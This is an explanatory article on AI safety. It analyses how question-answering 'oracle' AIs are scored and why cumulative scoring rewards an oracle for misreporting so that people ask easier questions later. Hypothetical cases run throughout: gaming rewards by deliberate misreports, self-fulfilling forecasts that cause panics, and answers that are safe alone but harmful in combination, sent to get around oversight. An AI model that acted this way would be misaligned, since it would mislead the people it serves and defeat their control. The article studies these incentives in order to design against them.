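# Per-question and cumulative rewards for question-answering AI, and the incentive to shape later questions

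## Question-answering AI and how its answers are rewarded

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system intended to affect the world only by answering questions. Its developers must decide what counts as a good answer and how to combine the scores for separate answers. They can use per-question scoring, which means choosing or training each answer only for its score on that question, or cumulative scoring, which means aiming for a high total over a series of questions. The choice matters because an answer can change what people ask next. Under cumulative scoring, a worse answer now may raise the total by leading to easier questions later. Question steering means giving an answer partly because of its effect on which questions come later, who asks them, or what state of the world they concern.

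### The oracle proposal

The proposal is much older than today's chatbots. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He was defending the idea on a mailing list by the end of 2005, though he added that "preferred option" might be too strong a term for it. In *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that an oracle's goal seemed easier to specify than that of the rival plan at the time. That plan was an AI that would remake the world according to "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An oracle could instead be told to find the most accurate answer within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and to print it on ten pages. People could then ask for a cancer drug, or for advice on building more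 ambitious AI, before launching any AI that acts by itself.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews methods of controlling an oracle and finds considerable challenges even in so narrow a design. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range objectives without waiting for instructions. In *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Katja Grace (2014) notes that each type could more or less do the work of the others. For example, people who ask an oracle for a plan and then follow it have something close to a genie. On this view, the types differ mainly in the precautions that suit them, which for an oracle means confinement with a single channel for its answers.

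Even a perfectly confined AI affects the world through what it tells people, as *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out. Michael Wilson, whose message Bostrom was answering in 2005, had already argued that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise the world with the asker as its intermediary.

An answer can also influence events when it is a prediction rather than a plan. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company fails because of the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke model the same effect in a simulated market of 26 fictional companies. When the public sees a forecast, the company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast.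 If a company would have made 6, a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 comes out exactly right, because 4.2 plus 6.3 is 10.5. Because they wrote the public's reaction into the simulation, it shows how a forecast can make itself true, but not how often real forecasts do.

Some early advocates hoped that an oracle would need no goals and would just answer questions. Grace reproduces an old reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, who argues that a very capable oracle has to decide what to learn, how to think and which of all possible responses to output. He counts that selection as powerful optimisation, even if the oracle looks passive from outside. It is debatable whether this amounts to having goals, and Grace lists whether oracles without goals are feasible as an open question. Still, anyone who trains a question-answering system has to supply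 some standard of success, and in the cases relevant here that standard is a number.

### Rewarding a single forecast

Suppose an official at a ministry of agriculture asks a forecasting system one yes-or-no question every morning, such as whether more than 20 millimetres of rain will fall in the northern province tomorrow, or whether bread will run short in the capital this week. The system replies with a probability. Later, a program compares the reply with what happened and assigns a number, called the reward. The system's policy, which training changes, is the rule that takes everything the system has in front of it that morning (the question, the data and the record of earlier days) and produces an answer, or a probability for each possible answer.

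The ministry would like the reward to favour honest probabilities. A proper scoring rule does this: under such a rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome expects the best score by reporting its true belief. A standard example, of the type named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, sets *y* to 1 if the event happens and to 0 if it does not, writes *p* for the reported probability, and pays

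R = 1 − (y − p)²

Let *q* be the probability that the system actually assigns to the event. Its expected reward is then

E[R] = 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²
  = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The report *p* appears only in the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and lowers the average reward otherwise. If *q* is 0.7, the average reward is 0.79 for an honest report, 0.75 for a hedged report of 0.5, and 0.70 for a confident report of 1.

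The square matters because under the alternative 1 − |y − p|, the same forecaster would expect 0.58 from honesty and 0.70 from reporting certainty, so it would do best to exaggerate. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for rules that avoid this. For any strictly convex, differentiable function *g*, the reward for an answer *o* about a quantity *F* is g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). The expected reward is highest when *o* is the expected value of *F*. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule, apart from a term F² that the forecaster's answer is assumed not to affect.

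That assumption is important, and it may not always hold. Tomorrow's rainfall does not depend on what the ministry publishes today, but a bread shortage might. Suppose that publishing a forecast of 30% leaves the chance of a shortage at 30%, while publishing 95% sets off panic buying and raises the chance to 95%. Each forecast matches the chance of a shortage after people have read it. The first scores 0.79 on average and the second about 0.95, because the squared rule gives accurate forecasts a higher average score when the outcome is nearly certain. This happens within a single question, so per-question scoring does not prevent it.

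Under the same formula, an honest forecaster's expected score is 1 − q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the event. This is 0.75 for a coin toss and about 0.99 for an event with a 99% chance. A proper scoring rule removes the gain from misreporting the probability on a given question whose outcome is fixed, but expected scores still differ between questions. When scores add up over many days, a system can therefore score higher by getting easier questions.

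### Adding rewards over time

Everitt and colleagues follow the convention of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, and define a policy's value as the expected sum of rewards from following it. Developers still have to choose which days' rewards to include in the sum and how much weight to give each day.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives *k* days from now is multiplied by γᵏ, so later rewards are ignored entirely only if γ is 0. If γ is 0.9, tomorrow's reward has a weight of 0.9, a reward a week away about 0.48, and a reward a month away about 0.04. Even so, the weights of all the days after today add up to 9, compared with 1 for today.

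An episode is the stretch of interaction over which the optimisation adds up rewards. Tuesday's score affects how the ministry's developers adjust Monday's answer if they treat a year as an episode, but not if they treat each day as one.

For oracles, "episodic" often means more than that. In *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, Armstrong (2019) calls a design episodic if the oracle runs for a single episode, gets its reward by the end of it, receives no further questions before then, and is motivated only to perform well on that episode. The ministry's rainfall question can meet the timing conditions if the official waits for the weather before typing in the next question. The bread question can't meet them at one question a day, because six more questions arrive before anyone knows the outcome. The ministry would have to ask less often or score the answer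 early using an estimate, and what makes an episode boundary tight is a separate problem. The motivation condition is even harder to meet, because scheduling can't ensure it.

### Planning for reward and learning from it

If a system plans for reward, we can infer that it will give the answer that would earn the most reward. It uses some model of the ministry and the scoring program to predict what each possible answer would lead to, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. If a misleading forecast would earn the most reward, and the model is good enough to predict this, the system gives that forecast the first time it has the chance.

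Training may produce a system that does not pursue reward. Developers typically run the policy, record the scores, and adjust the system's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure does not require the system even to represent reward. A system trained this way might overstate shortages because overstatement scored well in the past, and it might continue after the ministry has stopped scoring its answers. It might also miss a manipulation that would score very well but never came up during training.

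Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the discussion under Armstrong's contest post, objected to arguments that ignore this difference. He wanted arguments showing that training will find a model with some property. Contestants tended to argue instead that the property is the best way to get high reward, so a model trying to get high reward will have it.

Evan Hubinger, a contestant in the same discussion, gave an example where the two differ. Hubinger wanted to prevent an oracle's answers from making people easier to predict and thereby reducing its loss (the penalty for error) on related questions. The proposal was to subtract from each answer's loss the average loss on the other answers, so that the losses always sum to zero. A planner that cares about the total would then gain nothing by making every question easier. But Hubinger noticed that the subtracted average does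 not depend on the answer being adjusted. Gradient descent, the usual method of improving a network by small steps that reduce its loss, therefore treats the average as a constant. Subtracting a constant does not change the steps, so training would produce the same system as before.

So a change in scoring that would transform a planner's behaviour can leave a trained system's behaviour unchanged. Another concern is that training on rewards could produce a planner, possibly one with aims that extend beyond the episodes it trained on. Arguments about incentives apply most directly to planners. Applying them to other systems also requires an argument about what training would produce.

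### Why Armstrong and O'Rourke required episodic reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke modelled the most extreme form of the planner, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that maximises reward. At least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, which brings the highest reward available. They reasoned that a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones, and did not offer the model as a forecast.

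One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick its answer from a short list that people have judged safe. The list might be "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the shortest one that could do harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke call it "crucial" that the reward be episodic, meaning that the oracle optimizes only for the reward for its next output and not for the state of the world after many questions. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination.

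Their example uses two oracles, which they treat as similar to one oracle whose reward is spread over several questions. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can check the first half by itself, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second, and no problem arises. If they can check only the whole answer, they can't settle either reward until both halves are in. The oracles can then send two messages that are each safe alone but dangerous together, and both are rewarded when somebody reads the combination.

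The number of possible message sequences grows quickly with daily use. If a ministry vetted all 32 five-bit messages and accepted one each working day, by Friday it would have received one of 33,554,432 possible sequences, without having vetted any of them as a sequence. A system rewarded for the week as a whole could have reason to send the first fifth of a harmful message on Monday. If Monday's reward is final before Tuesday's question, and the system aims only to maximize that reward, then sending the other four-fifths later would add nothing to what it is maximizing on Monday.

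## Scoring one answer and scoring a run of answers

One added term separates a system that aims for Monday's reward from a system that aims for the week's total. Let *h* stand for everything the system has in front of it when a question arrives, let *a* be a possible answer, and let r(h, a) be the expected score on the present question if the system gives that answer. Under per-question scoring, the system picks the answer that maximizes

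r(h, a)

Under cumulative scoring, it picks the answer that maximizes

r(h, a) + γV(h, a)

Here γ is the discount factor and V(h, a) is the continuation value, the expected total of later scores given the answer chosen now. If R₁ is the score on the next question, R₂ the score on the one after, and so on, V(h, a) is the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … This total also depends on how the system answers the later questions. The calculations below assume that it answers them to maximize the total from then on.

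When γ is 0, the second objective is the same as the first. Economists call a forecaster with this objective myopic. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012), for example, models myopic traders as maximizing only their expected payoff for the current round.

A large continuation value does not by itself change anything, because only differences between answers matter. Suppose *a* is the best answer to the present question and *b* is a worse one. A cumulative scorer prefers *b* when

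γ[V(h, b) − V(h, a)] > r(h, a) − r(h, b)

The right side is what the worse answer costs now, and the left side is what it gains later, after discounting.

### When the two objectives agree

The two objectives pick the same answers if two conditions hold. First, today's answer has no effect on which questions come later, what data the system will have when they come, or how the events they concern turn out. Second, each score depends only on the question, the answer to it and the outcome.

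To prove this, take any two answers to today's question, *a* and *b*. After giving *b*, the system could follow any plan available after *a* by carrying on as if it had given *a*. It would meet the same questions with the same probabilities, give the same replies and collect the same expected scores. So the best later total after *b* is at least as high as the best later total after *a*. Swapping *a* and *b* in this argument gives the reverse, so the two totals are equal. V(h, a) is therefore the same for every answer, and adding it to every expected score leaves their order unchanged. This holds at each question in the run and for any γ, except that an endless run needs γ below 1 to keep the totals finite.

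A design by Armstrong and O'Rourke meets the condition. It adds up an oracle's scores on several questions, but an automatic system awards those scores only on the rare occasions when it hides all the answers from people. No scored answer can then influence another question or its outcome, so the oracle maximizes the sum by answering each question as well as it can.

The requirement about data matters even when answers do not affect later questions. If users rate only the answer they receive, the feedback depends on which answer the system gives. A system rewarded for its cumulative score may then try a doubtful answer to learn whether people like it, and this ordinary exploration is enough to make the two objectives differ. An answer can also change the next question without making the objectives differ. For example, replacing a question whose probability is 0.3 with one whose probability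 is 0.7 gains nothing under the squared rule, because an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.79 on both.

The proof also covers forecasts that affect their own outcomes, like the one about the bread shortage, so agreement between the two objectives does not guarantee honesty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied such forecasts in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For every strictly proper rule (one under which any misreport lowers the expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome), they found cases where exactly one forecast would match the forecaster's belief once published, but a different forecast scores higher. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors above 5–10% were common.

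Something similar can happen when a forecast is scored against a later forecast because nobody can check the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a forecaster who believes 0.49 but reports 0.99. The next forecaster has almost no information of their own, so they believe the report and repeat it. The first forecaster is paid based on that second report, so the lie raises their payoff from about −0.693 to −0.055.

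### A misreport that pays on the next question

To isolate the effect of later questions, suppose the ministry's system forecasts rain, which no forecast can influence. On Monday the official asks whether more than 20 millimetres will fall in the northern province, and the probability is 0.6. If the system reports 0.6, the official sends a grain convoy north and asks on Tuesday whether it will arrive on time, which has a probability of 0.5. If the system reports 0.9, the official cancels the convoy and asks instead whether the capital's granary holds a week's supply, which has a probability of 0.99. The reward for each answer is 1 − (y − p)², as before.

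| Monday's report | Expected score on Monday | Probability in Tuesday's question | Expected score on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.9901 | 1.6601 |

Tuesday's report is honest in both rows, because no later question follows it and the rule is proper. Overstating the chance of rain on Monday lowers that day's reward by 0.09 but raises Tuesday's by 0.2401. A rule that rewards honesty on each question alone therefore rewards a misreport when the two rewards are added. The official is worse off both for getting a bad rain forecast and for getting an answer about the granary instead of the convoy.

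The expected-score formula from the previous section gives the general condition. If the report differs from the true probability by δ, the expected score on the present question falls by δ², whatever the true probability is. Write ΔV for the resulting increase in continuation value. The misreport pays when

γΔV > δ²

In the example, this means γ > 0.09/0.2401, or about 0.375. If the official's choice permanently determined whether every later question was a coin toss or near-certain, the later gain would be 0.2401/(1 − γ) before the first day's discount, and the threshold would fall to about 0.27.

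The squared rule also limits how large a misreport can be and still raise the total expected score. An honest forecaster's expected score on a single question lies between 0.75 and 1, so steering one later question can gain at most 0.25, enough to offset the loss from a misreport of up to 0.5. Steering four later questions, without discounting, could offset the loss from any misreport short of giving a certain event a probability of zero.

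A system that could choose any report would get the highest total from the smallest misreport that changed the official's mind, which might not be 0.9. If the official cancelled the convoy at any forecast of 0.8 or more, for example, a report of 0.8 would lower the score for that answer by only 0.04, and the total would rise to about 1.71.

A small misreport barely lowers the current reward, so it can raise the total when people respond gradually. Suppose that each percentage point added to the rain forecast raises the chance of the granary question by one percentage point. Overstating by δ then adds 0.2401γδ in discounted later reward and loses δ² now. The gain is proportional to δ and the loss to its square, so a small enough overstatement raises the total for any γ above 0. The best overstatement is about 0.12γ, which shrinks as later rewards are discounted more heavily. With γ equal to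 1, the system reports about 0.72 and gains about 0.014 over honesty. With γ equal to 0.1, it reports about 0.612 and gains about 0.00014.

### Why predictable questions score higher

The example depends on the granary question having a higher expected score than the convoy question. Under the squared rule, an honest forecaster's expected score at probability *q* is 1 − *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is one half. The curve of this score against *q* is convex, so a straight line joining any two points on it lies above the curve between them.

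Other proper rules have convex curves too. For a fixed report, the expected score is *q* times the score if the event happens, plus 1 − *q* times the score if it does not, where *q* is the true probability. This is a straight line in *q*, and each possible report has its own line. Under a proper rule, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, so the honest forecaster's expected score at each *q* is the height of the highest line there. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex. If honesty is strictly best, each line touches the edge at only one point, so the edge has no straight stretches and is strictly convex.

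*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, credits this result to the statistician Leonard Savage, along with its converse: reading scores off the tangent lines of any strictly convex curve gives a proper rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) states the same theorem with the sign reversed, using a concave function called the entropy of the rule. The expected score lost by misreporting is the vertical gap, at the true probability, between the convex curve and its tangent at the reported probability. For the squared rule this gap is δ².

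A different proper rule would therefore not give every question the same expected score. That would require a flat curve, which is not strictly convex. Developers could tilt the curve by adding a fixed bonus to the score whenever the event happens. Honesty would still be optimal because the bonus does not depend on the report, but the curve would remain strictly convex, so some questions would have higher expected scores than others.

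The logarithmic rule, which scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, gives a similar result in the two-question example. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected score by about 0.31, and moving from the coin toss to the near-certain question raises it by about 0.64. The misreport therefore increases the cumulative reward once γ exceeds about 0.49.

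This curvature is useful because it rewards forecasters for finding things out. Suppose a forecaster would put the probability at 0.5, but some research would show that it is really either 0.1 or 0.9, with each equally likely. Doing the research raises the expected score from 0.75 to 0.91. Under cumulative scoring, a system can get the same kind of gain without learning anything, by giving an answer that leads the official to ask an easier question.

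### Forecasters who trade more than once

Researchers had already studied a version of this problem in prediction markets, where people bet on an event and the price serves as a probability. In a design by the economist Robin Hanson, each trader replaces the market's current probability with a new one. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. The trader cannot change the old probability's score, so under a proper scoring rule, anyone who trades only once does best by reporting honestly. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) studied what happens when people trade more than once.

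Their basic case has two traders, Alice and Bob, who each have private information. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Bob reports honestly because he has only one turn, and Alice reports honestly on her last turn. The final price therefore reflects what both of them know, which fixes the total profit they expect to share, so Alice does best with the first report that leaves Bob the least expected profit. Her continuation value comes from Bob's mistakes, whereas the ministry's system gained from easier questions.

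Whether lying helps a trader depends on how her information is related to the other traders' information. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, traders bet on whether a batch of products contains good or poor materials. A product breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.1 if they are poor, and each trader knows only whether their own broke. If the quality of the materials were known, one trader's experience would not help predict another's. With information of this kind, immediate honesty is the only equilibrium under the logarithmic rule, meaning the only set of strategies from which no trader gains by deviating alone. In an election, each voter knows only their own vote, the votes are independent, and together they determine the result. With information of this kind, honesty is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once.

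Chen and colleagues work out a small example of bluffing. Alice and Bob each see one fair coin toss, and the market is on whether both coins came up heads, so the price starts at 0.25. If Alice sees tails, she knows the answer is no. She can report honestly on her first turn by moving the price to 0, which earns her about 0.288. She can also pretend to have seen heads by moving the price to 0.5, and she expects to lose about 0.405 on that trade. But half the time Bob has heads and raises the price to 0.75, and Alice then earns about 1.386 by moving it to 0. Bluffing therefore also earns her 0.288 on average, so she is indifferent between the two. In equilibrium, she bluffs one third of the time when she has tails. Because Bob knows this, he raises the price only to 0.75 instead of 1, which also leaves Alice something to earn when both coins are heads.

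Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, extended the analysis beyond these cases. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who has the other, as with a barometer reading and a look at the clouds. They are complements if each is worth more, as with temperature and dew point, which predict rain much better together. Traders reveal strongly substitutable information at once but hold back strongly complementary information as long as they can. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, derived three conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for honest trading, and judged them hard to satisfy in practice.

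Whether early honesty is optimal also depends on the scoring rule. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) examines traders whose information follows a joint normal distribution. Early honesty is optimal under the logarithmic rule if the correlation between the traders' information is low enough, but it is never optimal under the quadratic rule for a trader who forecasts twice.

Ban's preferred remedy is to give later forecasts less weight. The ratio of the first forecast's weight to the second's must be at least the ratio of later gain to immediate loss for every misreport the trader might make. In the rain example that ratio is 0.2401/0.09, or about 2.67, the reciprocal of the discount threshold of 0.375. With normally distributed information, some finite weighting always restores honesty unless the traders' information is perfectly correlated. This works because a small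 misreport by Alice causes only a small error in Bob's forecast, which lowers his score very little under a proper rule. Alice's later gain therefore shrinks with the square of the misreport, as does her immediate loss. If an official responds gradually to the rain forecast, however, the later gain is proportional to the misreport. The ratio of gain to loss then grows without limit as the misreport shrinks, so no finite weighting is enough.

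Markets are also partly protected by other traders. In the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), these traders notice that a manipulated price looks wrong and bet against it, which partly undoes the change. A ministry with a single oracle lacks this defence, because nobody is paid to correct the oracle's forecast before the official chooses the next question.

It is less clear that people exploit these opportunities. Rahul Sami, one of Chen's co-authors, said in a news article on an early version of the research (*Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*, The University Record) that bluffing might be profitable in many settings. Jian and Sami later tested the theory in laboratory markets (*Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, 2012). When participants traded in a fixed order, those with complementary information delayed more, as the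 theory predicts, but they did not bluff more. When participants could trade at any time, the theory's predictions failed. Participants may have delayed more without bluffing more because holding back takes less calculation than bluffing, which requires working out how someone else will misread a false report. The experiments are weak evidence about an AI system, which could have far more practice than a laboratory participant at finding profitable misreports.

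## The argument for steering, premise by premise

The rain example is one case of a more general argument for steering, which has four premises:

1. The system's answers affect which questions come later, who asks them, or the events they concern.
2. Those later questions differ in expected score.
3. Training or planning optimises the system for its total score.
4. The system can predict the effects of its answers well enough to use them.

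If all four premises hold, some answers have a higher continuation value than others, and the system gives a worse answer now whenever the later gain exceeds the present loss. The premises don't specify how large the gain is. When two answers are equally good now, such as two wordings of the same forecast that prompt different follow-up questions, the system chooses the one with the higher later scores, even if the gain is tiny. Nobody could detect this by comparing the forecast with the outcome.

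### How an answer changes later scores

The granary question was on an easier topic, but an answer can also raise later scores by changing who asks. Suppose two officials share a system and rate its answers. The demanding one gives 0.6 on average and the lenient one 0.9, so the system averages 0.75 as long as they ask equally often. If a long, technical answer leads the demanding official to stop asking, the average rises to 0.9 even though the answers haven't improved.

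An answer can also change how many questions follow. For example, the answer "Ask again at six, when the wind has settled" prompts a second question that a complete answer would have made unnecessary.

The AI can also make the world more predictable. A forecast of severe bread shortages might lead the government to introduce rationing. The size of the ration would then determine consumption, so questions about consumption would be easy to answer for months. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes write that because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or under the control of a malign superintelligence.

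A system can also gain by answering badly, even if no person reacts to its answers. Some developers use curriculum learning, in which a program picks training material according to how well the model is doing. Suppose one placement question, about an event with a 99% chance, determines the next nine. If the model scores above 0.9, the program assigns nine coin tosses. Otherwise, it assigns nine more questions about events with a 99% chance. Under the squared rule, an honest model's expected total is about 7.8. A model that answers 50% on the placement question scores only 0.75 there, but it gets the easier questions, which raises its expected total to about 9.7.

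One objection to the first premise is that developers can fix the questions in advance. If the ministry wrote a year's questions in January, no answer could change what it asks. But Monday's forecast of a bread shortage could still change whether bread runs short on Friday. When people will read an oracle's answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose correct answers would be the same if no one read the oracle's response. The argument for steering fails for a fixed list of rainfall questions, because the oracle's answers change neither the later questions nor the rain. It is harder to rule out both effects when people want advice, because useful advice changes what they do and often what they need to ask next.

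### How much questions differ

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven language models 40 resolved questions from the prediction market site Manifold. The choice of question explained 85.2% of the variance in final squared error, and the choice of model explained 0.5%. On two other sets of questions, tested with an earlier version of the method, the choice of question explained 77% and 61%.

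These figures overstate what a system could gain by steering, because part of the variance is luck and a system can use only the differences it can foresee. If all seven models give an event a 30% chance and it happens, they all score badly on that question, but none of them could have identified it beforehand as one to avoid.

Some differences in score between questions are foreseeable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that even a forecaster who knows only how often events of a given kind happen expects better scores on rare events than on even-odds ones. Forecasters who choose their own questions can get better scores by picking easier ones, so *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) avoids ranking forecasters by their raw scores. An oracle does not pick its questions, but it may be able to influence the person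 who does.

### Whether a full record removes the gain

An exchange in the comments under Armstrong's contest post began with Hubinger's proposal that a person consult the oracle on smaller questions while working out the answer to a larger one. Christiano remarked that if the oracle cares about more than its current question, any design has a problem, because the oracle will answer question one so as to get an easier question two. Wei Dai, whom *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* lists as the winner of one of the main prizes, questioned whether influencing the second question helps a system that can see everything that came before.

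Dai replied that this can only change which inputs the oracle receives, and does not improve its performance on any particular input. Dai assumed that each question comes with a full history, including all earlier questions and answers. If the oracle did something on question one to make question two easier, that action is already in the history attached to question two, so it does not change how easy that particular input is.

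Whether this matters depends on the system's objective. Let *x* be a complete input, meaning a question with its history, and let s(x) be the best expected score on it. If developers judge the system on a fixed set of inputs, its objective is the sum of w(x)s(x), where the weights w(x) do not depend on the system's answers. Dai is right that steering gains nothing under this objective. But under cumulative scoring, the weight on each input is the probability that it will arrive, which depends on earlier answers. Overstating the chance of rain changes whether the official asks the convoy question or the granary question, without making either one easier.

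Dai then withdrew the assumption of a full history, because the first oracle might escape and give the second a false record. A gap in the record would have the same effect. Suppose the system receives the question "Will bread run short tomorrow?" with no record of Monday's forecast. The input is the same whatever that forecast was, but the chance of a shortage may be 30% or 95%, depending on how people reacted to it. The best expected score on this input is about 0.79 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. Monday's answer therefore changes s(x), so even a system judged on a fixed set of inputs can gain by steering.

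### What training selects

Christiano's objection that one should reason from what training selects applies to the third premise. He had in mind developers collecting data and then choosing the parameters that best predict it. The data comes from a world containing AI systems, possibly including earlier versions of the oracle, but it does not change while developers compare candidates. A candidate that would have steered people towards easier questions gets no credit for it, because developers score every candidate on the same recorded questions.

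The objection holds for systems trained this way, which get no direct reward for steering. But a system can get one if developers train it on live questions and credit later scores to earlier answers. The third premise is therefore a claim about the training procedure, and developers can test part of it by checking whether Tuesday's score can affect how training adjusts Monday's answer.

Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data, in which its answers never affected later questions. The oracle might still aim to maximise total accuracy, because that policy fits the data as well as a policy of making each answer accurate. One reader commented that oracles would obviously be myopic by default. The authors' side replied that myopia was more likely than not under this training procedure, but that nothing in training pushed towards it and no one could guarantee it or test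 for it at the time.

### How well the system has to predict

A misreport can raise the system's expected total reward even if the system is unsure what the official will ask next. Officials are erratic, and a system that forecasts rain well may be poor at predicting questions. Suppose that reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 leads the official to ask about the granary with probability *c*, and that otherwise the official asks about the convoy as before. The expected later gain is 0.2401*c* and the immediate loss is 0.09. Without discounting, the misreport raises the expected total reward if *c* is above 0.375. If a report of 0.8 has the same effect on the official, *c* only has to exceed about 0.17.

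A system that learns from its scores need not predict the official's reaction, but chance variation in those scores makes the gain harder to detect. When the official is certain to switch questions, the misreport of 0.9 gains about 0.15 over two days. After about 8 trials of each answer, this gain is as large as the standard error of the measured difference. When the official responds gradually, the best misreport gains only about 0.014, and reaching the same point takes about 300 trials of each answer. A ministry asking one question a day would need years to run that many trials, while a large training run could complete them quickly.

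### Totals, averages, losses and baselines

Which kind of steering is rewarded also depends on how developers combine the scores. If the number of questions is fixed, a system gives the same answers whether it maximises its total reward, maximises its average reward or minimises its total squared error. If an answer can affect how many questions follow, these objectives can favour different answers. The table compares three possible futures for an honest forecaster, where the loss on a question is (y − p)², or 1 minus the reward.

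| Later questions | Total reward | Average reward | Total loss | Total reward minus honest expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 coin tosses | 15.00 | 0.75 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 10 events at 99% | 9.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0 |
| None | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

A system maximising total reward does best with the twenty coin tosses, because even a hard question adds 0.75. Rubi and Johannes observe that total accuracy is highest with a rapid stream of questions, preferably easy ones. A system maximising average reward does best with the ten easy questions. It can also benefit from stopping early, because if it has averaged 0.95 so far, it expects a coin toss to lower its average. Rubi and Johannes add that various weighted averages would still leave a reason to steer.

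Under total loss, the best future is one with no questions, so a system might give answers that discourage people from coming back. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a related result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define the agent's death as the point after which it observes nothing and takes no more actions, which is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. The agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately if rewards are never negative, but takes such an action whenever it can if rewards are always negative. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore reverses its behaviour, although adding a constant to every reward makes no difference when the agent cannot affect how long the interaction lasts.

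The incentive remains if developers choose a constant in between. If they subtract 0.9 from every reward, a question the system can answer with 99% confidence yields about 0.09, and a coin toss yields −0.15. The system then gains from getting more easy questions and fewer hard ones.

A baseline that varies with each question's difficulty works better. The last column of the table shows the scores after subtracting what an honest forecaster would expect to score on each question, which makes all three futures worth the same. But to set this baseline, developers would already need to know the system's honest probability for every question, which would make asking unnecessary.

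In practice, forecasting platforms estimate difficulty from other forecasters' results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes two such scores. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, takes the squared error on each question and subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty, based on how all the competing methods did. The forecasting site Metaculus has a peer score, which is 100 times the difference between the logarithm of a forecaster's probability and the logarithm of the geometric mean of everyone else's. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.8 when the others' mean was 0.4 scores about 69 points, and if everyone gave it 0.99, they all score zero.

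These scores are meant to make comparisons fair, and they remove most of the benefit of easy questions, but they create a different incentive. Under the squared rule, if the system's honest probability is *q* and a comparison forecaster reports *b*, the system's expected lead over that forecaster is (q − b)². The lead is zero on a question that everyone answers at 0.99, but 0.16 when the system's honest probability is 0.9 and the others report 0.5. A system aiming for a high total would therefore benefit from questions on which the others are badly wrong. If the others read its answers, it could also benefit from misleading them, as Alice did by bluffing in the prediction market.

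### Why self-fulfilling predictions are a separate problem

Question steering differs from a self-fulfilling prediction in that the incentive for it would vanish if only the present question counted. The system would then have no reason to overstate the rain forecast, because the misreport lowers Monday's score and helps only by raising Tuesday's. It would still have a reason to make the bread forecast that sets off panic buying, since the panic raises the score on that same forecast. Everitt and colleagues likewise find that a system answering a single question has an incentive to influence the world if people read the answer before the outcome determines its score.

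The test also settles a less obvious case. Suppose that on Tuesday, while Monday's bread forecast is still unscored, the system could give an answer that makes Monday's forecast come true. Rubi and Johannes warn that an oracle aiming for accuracy in hindsight would do this. Under per-question scoring, the incentive disappears because making Monday's forecast come true doesn't raise Tuesday's score, even though the prediction is self-fulfilling.

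Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their assumptions, three forecasts would be accurate once published: 10%, 60% and 90%. The squared rule gives the 10% and 90% forecasts the same expected score, 0.91, even though a run is unlikely after the first and likely after the second. The highest expected score, 0.946, comes from forecasting that a run is certain, which raises its probability to 94.6%. This is the best report even if the newspaper never asks another question.

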